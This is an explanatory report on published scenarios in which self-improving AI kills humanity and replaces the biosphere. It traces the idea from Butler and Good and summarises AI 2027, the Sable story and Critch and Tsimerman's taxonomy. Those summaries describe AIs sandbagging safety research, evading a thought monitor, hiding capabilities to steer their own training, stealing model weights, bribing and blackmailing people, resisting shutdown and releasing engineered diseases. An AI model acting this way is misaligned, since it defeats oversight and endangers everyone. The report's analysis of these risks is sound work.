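# Scenarios in which self-improving AI ends humanity and machines replace the biosphere

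## What the scenarios claim and where the idea came from

Several published scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) end with machines on Earth and no people. The machines dig ore, run power plants, build factories and repair one another, for ends that no human would have chosen. In the more extreme versions, all other life is gone too, including bacteria. The scenarios generally start in an AI company, where AI systems take over designing better ones, and often include a period when the machines still need people and so leave them alone.

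That outcome bundles together five claims, and two people who disagree about "AI extinction" may turn out to disagree about only one of them.

1. **AI improves itself.** AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress feeds on itself. The end product is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.
2. **Machines become self-sufficient.** They can mine, build, power and repair everything they need without human labour.
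3. **Humans die.** The usual word for the killing of all or almost all humans, intended or not, is omnicide. "Almost all" matters, because a few thousand survivors might recover, and extinction rules that out.
4. **Other life dies.** Plants, animals and microbes go too.
5. **The machine world persists.** The machines keep themselves going for a very long time afterwards.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A superintelligence could run in data centres that depend on human technicians for repairs as simple as replacing a cooling pump, and on human-run plants for chips. Machines that could do all this work themselves might still let people live. If something that kills only humans wiped them out, forests would survive, and many wild species would benefit from the end of farming and fishing. The British scientist James Lovelock thought that machines would have their own reasons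 to keep the living world going. Machines might also kill every living thing and then break down a few decades later because they couldn't make a part they needed.

The claims also need not come true in the order they are numbered. An AI that placed no value on its own survival, or that misjudged what it needed, could kill everyone before machines had become self-sufficient. The third claim would then be true and the second false, and the machines would stop when their power supply failed. The largest step is from the third claim to the fourth, because ending all life would mean killing even the microbes that live in rock far underground, rather than one species of large animal. The whole outcome cannot be more probable than its least probable part, so even a very strong case for self-improving AI leaves most of the argument to be made.

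### Biosphere, technosphere, mechanosphere

The vocabulary for planet-sized systems comes mostly from the earth sciences. *Biosphere* here means all living things on Earth and the parts of the air, water, soil and rock they inhabit. Some writers use it for the living things alone. *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere* (Turner, 2025) summarises the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky as identifying the biosphere with the sum of living organisms on the Earth's surface, which absorb solar energy and use it to build and maintain order. The wider sense is more useful for these scenarios because machines could ruin the air and water that living things depend on without targeting the living things themselves.

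The *technosphere* is the whole of human technology and the systems that run it. The word dates from around 1960, but the geologist Peter Haff gave it its current scientific meaning. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, defines it as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts. He includes computers and buildings, but also farm animals, agricultural soils, corporations, armies, legal treatises and most of the world's people. In a conversation with Hörl, he also included the bottles of water on the table.

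Haff describes people as parts of the technosphere, not as outside controllers of it. He gives three rules for how such a system works. First, it acts to ensure its own survival, which he calls its intrinsic purpose, though he adds that this implies no consciousness or intention. Second, its parts have to support that survival. Third, it ensures that they do by supplying people with what they need and by compelling or rewarding the behaviour that keeps energy and materials flowing. He concludes that the technosphere is largely beyond human control.

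"Purpose" may not add much to the physics. Haff's inventory matters more here because it includes humans, and he thinks the system cannot run without them. Rising energy use brings side effects, including new pathogens, cyber weapons and climate change. If these come faster than "biologically-limited humans" can adjust, he expects the technosphere to lose its internal coherence.

A *mechanosphere*, as used here, is a planet-wide system of machines that maintains and extends itself without living things. It is what would remain if Haff's network lost its humans but kept running and growing. The second and fifth claims together therefore amount to a conjecture that the technosphere could survive without its human parts. Haff's account excludes this possibility because it treats humans as obligate participants. Turner comes a little closer, warning that AI will speed up the technosphere and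 make it more autonomous, and that superintelligent agents may eventually care more about their own survival than about the biosphere's. He hopes instead for a "technobiosphere" that runs on renewable energy, recycles most of its waste and stops growing exponentially.

The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had already used the word "mechanosphere" in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980). Dukes, in *Assembling the Mechanosphere*, counts only six uses there and reads the word partly as an answer to the "noosphere", the planetary layer of mind imagined by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. For Deleuze and Guattari, a machine need not be the opposite of an organism, so they recognised no separate sphere of life or of mind, only one mechanosphere everywhere. This report uses the word more plainly, and in nearly the opposite sense, to mean machines instead of life.

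### How a harmless goal could lead to a dangerous one

The Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the danger lies in AI's indifference to people. Human survival requires scarce resources, and AIs may have other uses for them. Films usually show machines acting out of resentment or a lust for power, but the institute dismissed spontaneous robot rebellion as science fiction.

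These scenarios draw on two ideas, misalignment and instrumental convergence. An AI is misaligned when its goal differs from the one its makers intended, even if the difference looks harmless. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop this thesis.

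Suppose a superintelligent AI has the single goal of finding ever larger prime numbers. More computers would find more primes, so it has a reason to acquire computers, build power stations to run them, and take land for both. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it would find no more primes after that. People would be in its way because they occupy useful land and are the only creatures likely to try to switch it off. Nearly every step would be the same if the goal were making paperclips or winning at chess.

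The example works only if the AI's goal has no stopping point and the AI plans far enough ahead to see how a power station would help it. An AI built to find the first thousand primes and then stop has much less reason to take over anyone's farm. The example also shows only what such an AI would seek, not whether it could get it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that human drives toward dominance and acquisition came from natural selection, and that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily share them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, sees no reason why anyone would build robots with a drive for self-preservation. Both points count against the robot rebellions in films, but much less against the prime-number machine, which was given no such drive and guards its off switch only because it can't find primes when it is off. A better objection is that real AI systems may not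 pursue open-ended goals so single-mindedly. Whether they do depends on how people build and train them, which the thought experiment can't settle.

### From Butler's letter to Warwick's forecast

Most of the five claims are older than the computer. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, date the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *The Origin of Species*. The ingredients were already lying about. In 1844 the novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had marvelled at the "machines making machines" of industrial Manchester, and in 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, explaining natural selection to magazine readers, asked them to imagine boats that could have offspring. (Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they allow that their selection may lean toward the dystopian.)

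Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, combined these ideas in "Darwin Among the Machines", his letter of 13 June 1863 to a Christchurch newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler observed that machines were developing very quickly while animals and plants changed slowly, and that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for living things. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

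Butler did not expect the successors to kill anyone. He thought machines would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction. Without people, he argued, machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. This argument for human safety depends entirely on the second of the five claims being false. Butler recognised this. He wrote that the dependence would last only until the "reproductive organs of the machines" had developed in a way nobody could yet conceive, and he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

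It is hard to say how seriously to take that, because the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* records a long disagreement over whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to criticise him. He also kept changing his mind. In 1865 he argued that machines are extra limbs of the human body and should not be treated as a rival species. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the darker view, with machines as parasites on human greed. It also made the point, still relevant to self-sufficiency, that no single machine has to copy itself, because a whole society of different machines can reproduce collectively, much as specialised ants keep up a colony.

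In a talk at Cambridge around 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described how machines might evolve by natural selection without humans choosing among them. He imagined a robot with a brain made of wheels and bands. The bands tightened whenever two wheels turned together, so the robot learned by association. Such a machine might make others like itself, with small accidental variations, and those that supplied themselves most easily with fuel would last longest. Hardly anyone noticed the idea, because the paper was not published until 1994.

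George Eliot came nearest to describing a mechanosphere in her last book (1879). Her narrator foresees machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which put the less skilled out of work first and eventually make even the cleverest people redundant. Humans degenerate and gradually die out, without a massacre, and the planet fills with beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock" that carry on intricate activities without consciousness.

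Early twentieth-century writers worked out particular parts of the scenario, often the parts that go wrong for the machines. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), an all-providing Machine keeps humanity alive underground until the apparatus that repairs it breaks down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots revolt and surround the humans in their factory. The robots cannot make more robots without the founder's secret recipe, which is all the humans have to bargain with. Taylor and Dorin identify Čapek as the only author in their survey who engages much with the idea that people might control how machines reproduce. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the bleakest of these stories, humanity is gone and the surviving robots try and fail to build successors before corrosion destroys them, so the third claim holds but the fifth does not.

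Magazine stories introduced the idea of self-improvement. S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) has machines that no longer need human servicing and that design their own offspring, which Wright presented as the next stage of evolution. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and machines live together peacefully until aliens invade. The machines respond by designing a better machine, which leads to a still better one, and the last of these drives off the invaders and is the only surviving species on Earth. This ending is closer to the fourth claim than anything else in the survey, although the machines are not to blame for humanity's extinction. One of the last two humans takes comfort in the thought that the machines will go on, a sentiment that the roboticist Hans Moravec later defended in earnest.

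The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined self-reproducing machines that would carry humanity rather than take its place. In 1929 he described space habitats, about ten miles across, that could repair and copy themselves. The people inside would gradually replace their body parts with synthetic ones.

As late as 2018, Taylor and Dorin wrote that they knew of no serious scientific investigation of machines that design themselves. By then, there was already a well-known argument about such machines from the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1962) began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that people could build the equal of a human baby at many times the cost, and the equal of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask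 it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

The famous version of the argument, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is shorter. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's contribution was to derive runaway improvement from a definition and one premise, without evolution or reproduction. But "unquestionably" is too strong. It follows that the machine could design a better one, but the definition doesn't establish how much better, how quickly, or whether each round would be harder than the last. The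 passage also doesn't discuss mines, factories, or what happens to people.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that people quoting Good usually leave out this condition and the opening sentence of the paper, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

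Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, turned the idea into a forecast with dates. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) predicted that human dominance would end before long, and he gave his reasons in his book *March of the Machines*. He argued that humans dominate because of their intelligence, and that machines will soon be more intelligent. Economic incentives push people to automate, he wrote, and arms races push them to give weapons more autonomy. He added that self-modifying machines that happen to develop a will to survive will be harder to turn off. The Independent reported that he expected a computer to match some human thinking within 50 years and a possible machine takeover to begin by the end of the twenty-first century.

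One reviewer complained that Warwick never defined intelligence, and others argued that people could turn loyal machines against any rebels. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000), written with the committee of Britain's largest AI society, compared such forecasters to astrologers who borrow from astronomy. Some of the scorn was fair, since the 1997 edition's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen. It also promised robots more intelligent than humans within ten to fifty years, a period that ends in 2047. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, by the time of his later book on intelligence Warwick thought the only hope was for people to become cyborgs, with the capabilities of computers and human brains in one body.

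## Four published scenarios, step by step

Warwick put dates on a machine takeover but described few of the steps between a clever computer and human extinction. Three publications from 2025 describe those steps in four separate scenarios. The scenarios differ on five questions: what drives the self-improvement, when the machines stop needing people, whether anyone intends the deaths, how people die, and what happens to other life.

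### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the four scenarios, running month by month at first and then year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the catastrophic ending first and later added one in which humans keep control. They aimed for predictive accuracy and recommend neither ending. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level across the board, though their median estimates were later. In 2026 the group reported on its blog, AI Futures, that Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

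The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research, and the scenario measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI help yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual pace.

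The multiplier starts at 1.5 in early 2026, with a model named Agent-1. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027, Agent-3 to 4 in March and 10 by June, and Agent-4 to about 50 in September. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, but research goes only four times as fast because experiments still need computing time and each extra programmer adds less than the one before. The scenario also predicts that any burst of progress will run out. If research at the ordinary speed would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research at a hundred times that speed would hit them in 18 to 37 days.

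Agent-4 ends up with the wrong goals because OpenBrain mostly rewards success at hard tasks during training and can check honesty only in a few narrow areas. The model cares about success and treats the rest of its rules as an annoyance. It wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, since that happens all day long, but the collective does, for much the same reasons that a company resists being closed down. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as people care about the preferences of insects. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor, and it plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4.

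OpenBrain partly detects this. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been trying to do the work badly. A whistleblower leaks a memo about the finding to the press. A committee of executives and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. Human survival therefore depends on a single committee vote, which suggests that *AI 2027* puts little weight on the details of its plot.

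In the race ending, Agent-4 works out how to read neural networks, including its own, and rewrites much of itself as something closer to ordinary code. The result is Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain has an AI much better than the best human at every mental task. By the middle of 2028, the Agent-5 copies have done the equivalent of a century of thinking in six months.

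The machines still need people. At the end of 2027 humans could probably still shut Agent-5 down, so it relies on good advice, lobbying and perhaps some blackmail. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI does the planning. Large numbers of displaced workers come to build the factories, taking instructions from Agent-5 through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. On their own the zones would double their output in about a year, and trade with the human economy shortens that. The present world economy takes about twenty years to double. The main evidence for this growth rate is that a modern car factory produces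 its own weight in cars in less than a year. That is suggestive, but a car factory doesn't produce the steel mills, chip plants and power stations it depends on.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and look after everyone. The compromise is real, but both AIs are misaligned. By late 2029 most people live on a lavish basic income, and a few still trade with the robot economy, such as by collecting old equipment for scrap. Consensus-1 could already overpower humans, but it holds off because waiting improves its odds and people trust it more with every uneventful week.

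By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much in the way. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, so AI 2027 remarks in a footnote that arguably only a few people "actually died".

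By 2035 robots have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the Sun. Data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. A memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, and brain scans where appropriate, as the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". Only that phrase indicates that other life is gone. The scenario doesn't describe how the animals and plants died or whether Consensus-1 intended to kill them, and it doesn't mention microbes.

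Another footnote in *AI 2027* allows that if the Earth is special to Agent-4, the machines can preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. Nothing earlier in the plot forces the machines to clear the planet, so whether they do depends on what Agent-4 values. On the new Earth, bioengineered human-like creatures, related to people roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in imitation offices and approve of everything the machines do, because Agent-4's training left it with a taste for approval. The machines do not need these creatures to keep running, so the system still counts as a mechanosphere in practice.

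### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, put their scenario in the middle of their book-length argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The book makes the institute's long-standing argument about AI's indifference to humans. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates this argument with orangutans, whose forests people clear for land even though most people wish the animals well. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows the plot chapter by chapter.

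A company named Galvanic has trained a model, Sable, that has long-term memory, thinks in strings of numbers instead of words, and gets smarter the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI) to test it on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous, then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, quotes the book's calculation that Sable thinks more than a trillion number-strings that night, which would take a person fourteen thousand years if each were worth one English word.

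Yudkowsky and Soares trace Sable's motives to its training in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Training has given Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem, and never to waste a scarce resource, so it spends much of the night working on better ways to think. After an hour its thoughts have shifted so far from the patterns Galvanic knows that the alarm built to catch thoughts of escape no longer works. Sable realises it could do more if it were free. It can't simply leave, but it knows Galvanic will train it further in the morning on whatever thinking solved the problems. It repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while proving a few modest theorems, and avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis because that would attract attention. Galvanic's engineers then train those thoughts into every later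 copy and sell the copies to companies.

The copies recognise one another and start to cooperate. They steal the file that contains the model, obtain 2,000 GPUs and set up an unmonitored copy of Sable to coordinate the others.

Yudkowsky and Soares postpone the intelligence explosion that most readers would expect at this point. Sable tries to improve itself and finds that it has the same alignment problem as its makers. Ordinary training might change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand without that risk. So it remains short of superintelligence for about three years, earning and stealing money, befriending lonely people, and sabotaging rival AI projects. Sable has a reason not to build a better machine, at least until it can be sure that the machine will share its goals, whereas Good assumed that any machine able to design a better one would go ahead.

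Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that Sable can't kill everyone at this stage because nobody would be left to maintain its data centres. But some rival AI projects are beyond its reach, and it wants to weaken human control without wrecking the technology it depends on. So it releases an engineered disease that kills slowly and that only AI-designed treatments can hold off. Doctors turn to a smaller public version of Sable, so Sable chooses whom to save. Within six months a tenth of the world's population has died. The labour shortage ends all resistance to automation, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead workers.

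About three years after the first test, Sable understands its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself with the same memories and preferences. That version writes a better one, and Sable soon becomes a superintelligence. Within roughly a week it has built molecular factories better than those in living cells, and then self-replicating machines made mostly from elements in the air. The number of these machines may double as often as once an hour. Human labour stops mattering at about this time, if robots haven't already made it unnecessary.

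Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but in their story people would die even if it didn't. Fusion reactors multiply until getting rid of heat is the main limit on growth, and the AI uses the oceans as coolant, letting them boil. Anyone who survived the heat would die when solar collectors replaced the crops, or when a swarm of panels around the Sun cut off the light. After that the AI turns the matter of the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes.

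*Resources for Part II*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, says the scenario "isn't a prediction", because each step is one of many possibilities and a chain of such steps soon becomes improbable. It does stand by the outcome, which it compares to losing a chess game against a strong program whose moves nobody can foresee. But *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the same site, calls the final chapter an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, listing proposals such as artificial ribosomes and pulling hydrogen out of stars. It also cites the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who coined the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of a planet's ecosystems by self-replicating technology. Best guesses about the limits of physics are weaker evidence than they may appear, since a superintelligence could stop well short of those limits for its own reasons.

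Alexander likes the book but not the story. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his main complaint is a good one. He knows of nothing like Sable's sudden gain from running on more machines. That assumption turns a world of many AIs improving over years into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight, and he thinks the authors should have argued for it if they believe it. AI in Context's video retelling partly answers his complaint. It replaces the single giant mind that reasons in strings of numbers with many separate copies of a model that reasons in words, and the plot still works. So the book's plot depends less on the overnight jump than Alexander suggests, though the video's Sable still has to outwit its makers in one go.

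*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, offers a different defence. The authors write that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible path, and could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, skipping straight to the last chapter. This defence works equally well for a slow story and a fast one, which invites the charge of unfalsifiability. One critique in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

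### Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is a short paper dated the day the book came out. Andrew Critch, of an AI safety centre at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, set out to answer the question they hear most often when they mention extinction, "But how?". They take the opposite approach to storytelling from the book, giving five brief scenarios, one for each kind of omnicide they distinguish, and they leave solutions aside.

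Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort any such event by intention. If there was no intent to kill behind the deaths, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, they classify it by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI systems held that intent. Some events fit several categories (a government and its AI might both seek a war), so they take the categories in that order and assign the event to the first one that fits.

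In the three categories where the intent is human, AI makes the killing easier. In one, automation makes countries less dependent on trade with one another, so they have less to lose by fighting, and automated defences then escalate a border incident into a world war. In another, robotics companies that can mine and manufacture for themselves drift into armed conflict with governments. In the third, small groups that want humanity dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. None of these scenarios requires machines to replace the biosphere afterwards.

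Critch and Tsimerman describe the five categories as exhaustive, which is nearly true by definition for killings. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and apologise in case that is a mistake. The omission matters because George Eliot's version, in which machines make people redundant and humanity slowly fades away, would not fit any of the categories.

To decide what counts as intentional, Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a person who means to kill one victim and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. An attack meant for some people that kills nearly everyone therefore counts as intentional. The race ending of *AI 2027* clearly belongs under omnicide by AI. Sable is harder to place. It means its epidemic to kill, but if the last people die because the oceans boiled, the epidemic didn't kill them, and the tree has no separate branch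 for deaths that an AI foresees and doesn't mind.

### An economy with no use for people

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario for unintentional omnicide involves no secret plotting and hardly any self-improvement. By 2026 language models handle most business correspondence, and callers who reach a human ask for a machine because machines are more patient. From 2027 AI-assisted research makes humanoid robots common, and they soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on big-city streets. They are good listeners, and people make friends with them. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are sentient, partly because many robots have learned to argue fervently that they are. More and more places grant certain robots legal rights like those of humans.

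Meanwhile, AI advisers prove better than politicians at explaining policy and avoiding scandals, and human candidates promise to rubber-stamp the AIs' advice. Later, some countries let AI systems stand for office. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all work of economic value, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters.

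People die because land becomes too expensive to farm. In one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels and other machine infrastructure than under crops. Food supplies shrink, and fewer people can afford to eat. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines rises in some places. People protest, and some turn violent, but the machines outnumber them and kill them off "as pests". Within a few years of farming ending worldwide, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects.

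Calling this unintentional is slightly inaccurate because somebody intends to kill the protesters, but the label fits the great majority of deaths, which have other causes. A bigger problem is that Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why none of the money the robots give away goes on food, even though a small part of their earnings could feed humanity. The scenario also depends on every farming region following the same path. If a single country protected its fields, some people would survive, and the result might still count as omnicide but not as extinction.

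### An economy that harvests the biosphere

In omnicide by AI, Critch and Tsimerman begin with a careful society. In late 2026, companies start selling AGI, meaning AI that is superhuman at all essential economic work. A strong taboo develops against letting such systems affect anyone who hasn't agreed to it. AGI therefore operates freely only in special facilities, and acts on the outside world through human employees who carry out its instructions and know that robots could do their jobs if it were legal. Narrower AI systems face no such limits, because most people assume they have no goals of their own. They drive cars, write code and fill social media.

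That assumption is wrong. Many of the narrow systems learned by imitating humans and picked up something like a human desire to survive and thrive. Nobody built that desire in on purpose, so LeCun's doubt that anyone would want to doesn't rule out this scenario. One of the systems, which makes entertaining content for a social media company, notices two threats to its existence. People might switch it off, or they might die out in a disaster and stop supplying it with electricity. It acquires robots, supposedly to entertain viewers, and uses one of them to bribe and frighten an employee of an AGI company into copying the company's system. Then it asks the stolen AGI to take over the internet and upgrade it, and the AGI complies.

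This upgrade is a single jump copied from someone else's work, unlike the long research programme in *AI 2027*. The stolen system shows no ambition of its own and does what its new owner asks, so all the caution around AGI fails because of one frightened employee.

The two AGIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of humans side with them, and a world war kills a large part of humanity. The AGIs' side wins, and the survivors lead pleasant lives under their rule, many of them in love with AI companions meant to keep them quiet. The AGIs secretly build a fleet of robots and a self-contained economy. Once that economy can run without people, the AGIs begin harvesting "the organic biosphere, including humans" as building material and fuel for a new generation of carbon-based AI.

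The scenario ends there, and only that one sentence deals with non-human life. It makes this scenario the most explicit of the four about treating living things as raw material. But Critch and Tsimerman write only that the harvest *begins*, which doesn't establish that every living thing ends up in the machines. They also don't estimate how much carbon or energy the machines could get this way, or explain why the machines would prefer forests to limestone and sunlight.

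### The four compared

| Question | Race ending | Sable | Unintentional omnicide | Omnicide by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the self-improvement? | A company automates its research to win a race, and then Agent-4 designs its own successor | A trained drive for knowledge and skill, held back until Sable can keep its goals intact | Very little happens; AI helps engineers design better robots, and customers want them | A social media AI wants to survive and gets a stolen AGI to upgrade it |
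| When do machines stop needing people? | By about the end of 2029 | About three years after the first test | Around 2030 | Some time after a world war, in secret |
| Does anyone intend the deaths? | Yes, Consensus-1 does | Sable intends the epidemic and probably the rest | Nobody intends extinction, though machines kill protesters | Yes, the AGIs do, and humans also kill one another in the war |
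| How do people die? | Disease, then drones | Disease, then direct killing or heat, hunger and darkness | Hunger and pollution | War, then harvesting |
| What becomes of other life? | Only records of animals and plants remain; no mention of microbes | It dies as the oceans boil and the planet becomes machinery | No mention | The machines begin to use it as material and fuel |

In all four stories, machines take over human work before the last people die. Butler argued in 1863 that machines will look after the people who feed and repair them, and in these scenarios that holds only until machines can do this work themselves. Sable aims to keep part of its human workforce alive, and the social media AI treats losing its electricity as a risk. An AI that treats people well while it depends on them may be friendly, or it may be waiting until it no longer needs them. In *AI 2027*, people conclude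 that it is friendly.

People also do much to help the machines take over. They vote to continue, buy the robots, trust the AI doctor and side with the AGIs in the war, usually for sensible reasons. An outright robot revolt like the one in Čapek's play is only a small part of any of the plots.

The scenarios differ most in how much they depend on self-improvement. If research hit a hard limit soon after AI reached human level, the events in *AI 2027* would happen much later and Sable would never get its molecular factories. The starvation scenario would hardly change, because it needs only capable robots, cheap solar power and laws that let machines own things and vote. Omnicide by AI would change little until its final step. Rejecting Good's intelligence explosion therefore addresses about half of these scenarios.

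The scenarios also call for different remedies. An AI that shared human goals would prevent the endings of *AI 2027* and the Sable story. It might not prevent the starvation, because most of the robots in that scenario seem well behaved and the harm comes through markets and elections.

The four scenarios contain much less about non-human life than their reputation suggests. *AI 2027* covers the loss of animals and plants in half a sentence, and it concedes that the machines could leave the Earth alone. The starvation scenario doesn't mention wild species. Solar panels over former wheat fields would certainly harm some of them, but rats, weeds and soil bacteria could do well there. Only the plot of the Sable story guarantees the end of the whole biosphere, because it leaves no rock for the deepest microbes to live in.

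## From self-improving software to an economy without people

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how fast the improvement would go, and whether each round would be harder than the last. A small model makes both questions precise. Let A be the level of AI ability and R the total research done so far, and suppose that

A = k × R^r

where k is a constant and r measures how well research keeps paying off as it piles up. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that R grows at a rate equal to A. Better AI then does research faster, and more research makes better AI.

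Compare one doubling of R with the next. The next one takes twice as much research, because R is now twice as large. But the AI is 2^r times as able as it was, so it works 2^r times as fast. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of 2 ÷ 2^r, which is 2^(1−r). With r at 0.8 the factor is about 1.15, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at 1.2 it is about 0.87, and each doubling is quicker. If the first doubling takes a year, the differences soon become large:

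| r | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 20 years | 4 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | just under 6 years | 3 months |

At 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must break down before then. Something outside the equation has to stop the process, but we can't tell from the equation what that will be or when it will happen. At 0.8, the AI still improves every year, but without runaway growth.

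Doubling the constant k halves every doubling time but leaves the ratio between one doubling time and the next unchanged, so k affects how fast progress is but not whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", a term borrowed from epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade. It is risky to judge from a graph of recent progress whether improvements are compounding, because progress can be very fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

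The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous, since some people use it for any feedback and others only for a process that runs without humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore uses "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, with no growth in human labour or computing power. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee such acceleration. In the model above, AI does all the research, but the doublings still slow down when r is 0.8.

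### Chips and experiments as a brake

The model also leaves out everything that research needs besides thinking. To find out whether a new training method works, somebody has to run it, which ties up expensive chips and can take weeks. So a great deal depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose it does so poorly, and that

pace of research = 1 ÷ (0.5/thinking + 0.5/computing)

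with thinking and computing both starting at 1. Ten times as much thinking then raises the pace to about 1.8. Unlimited thinking raises it to 2 and no further. Under this rule a company could run a billion brilliant AI researchers and still only double its speed, until it got more chips. If thinking substitutes well for computing, on the other hand, the AI researchers can design smaller experiments and skip the useless ones, and the loop carries on.

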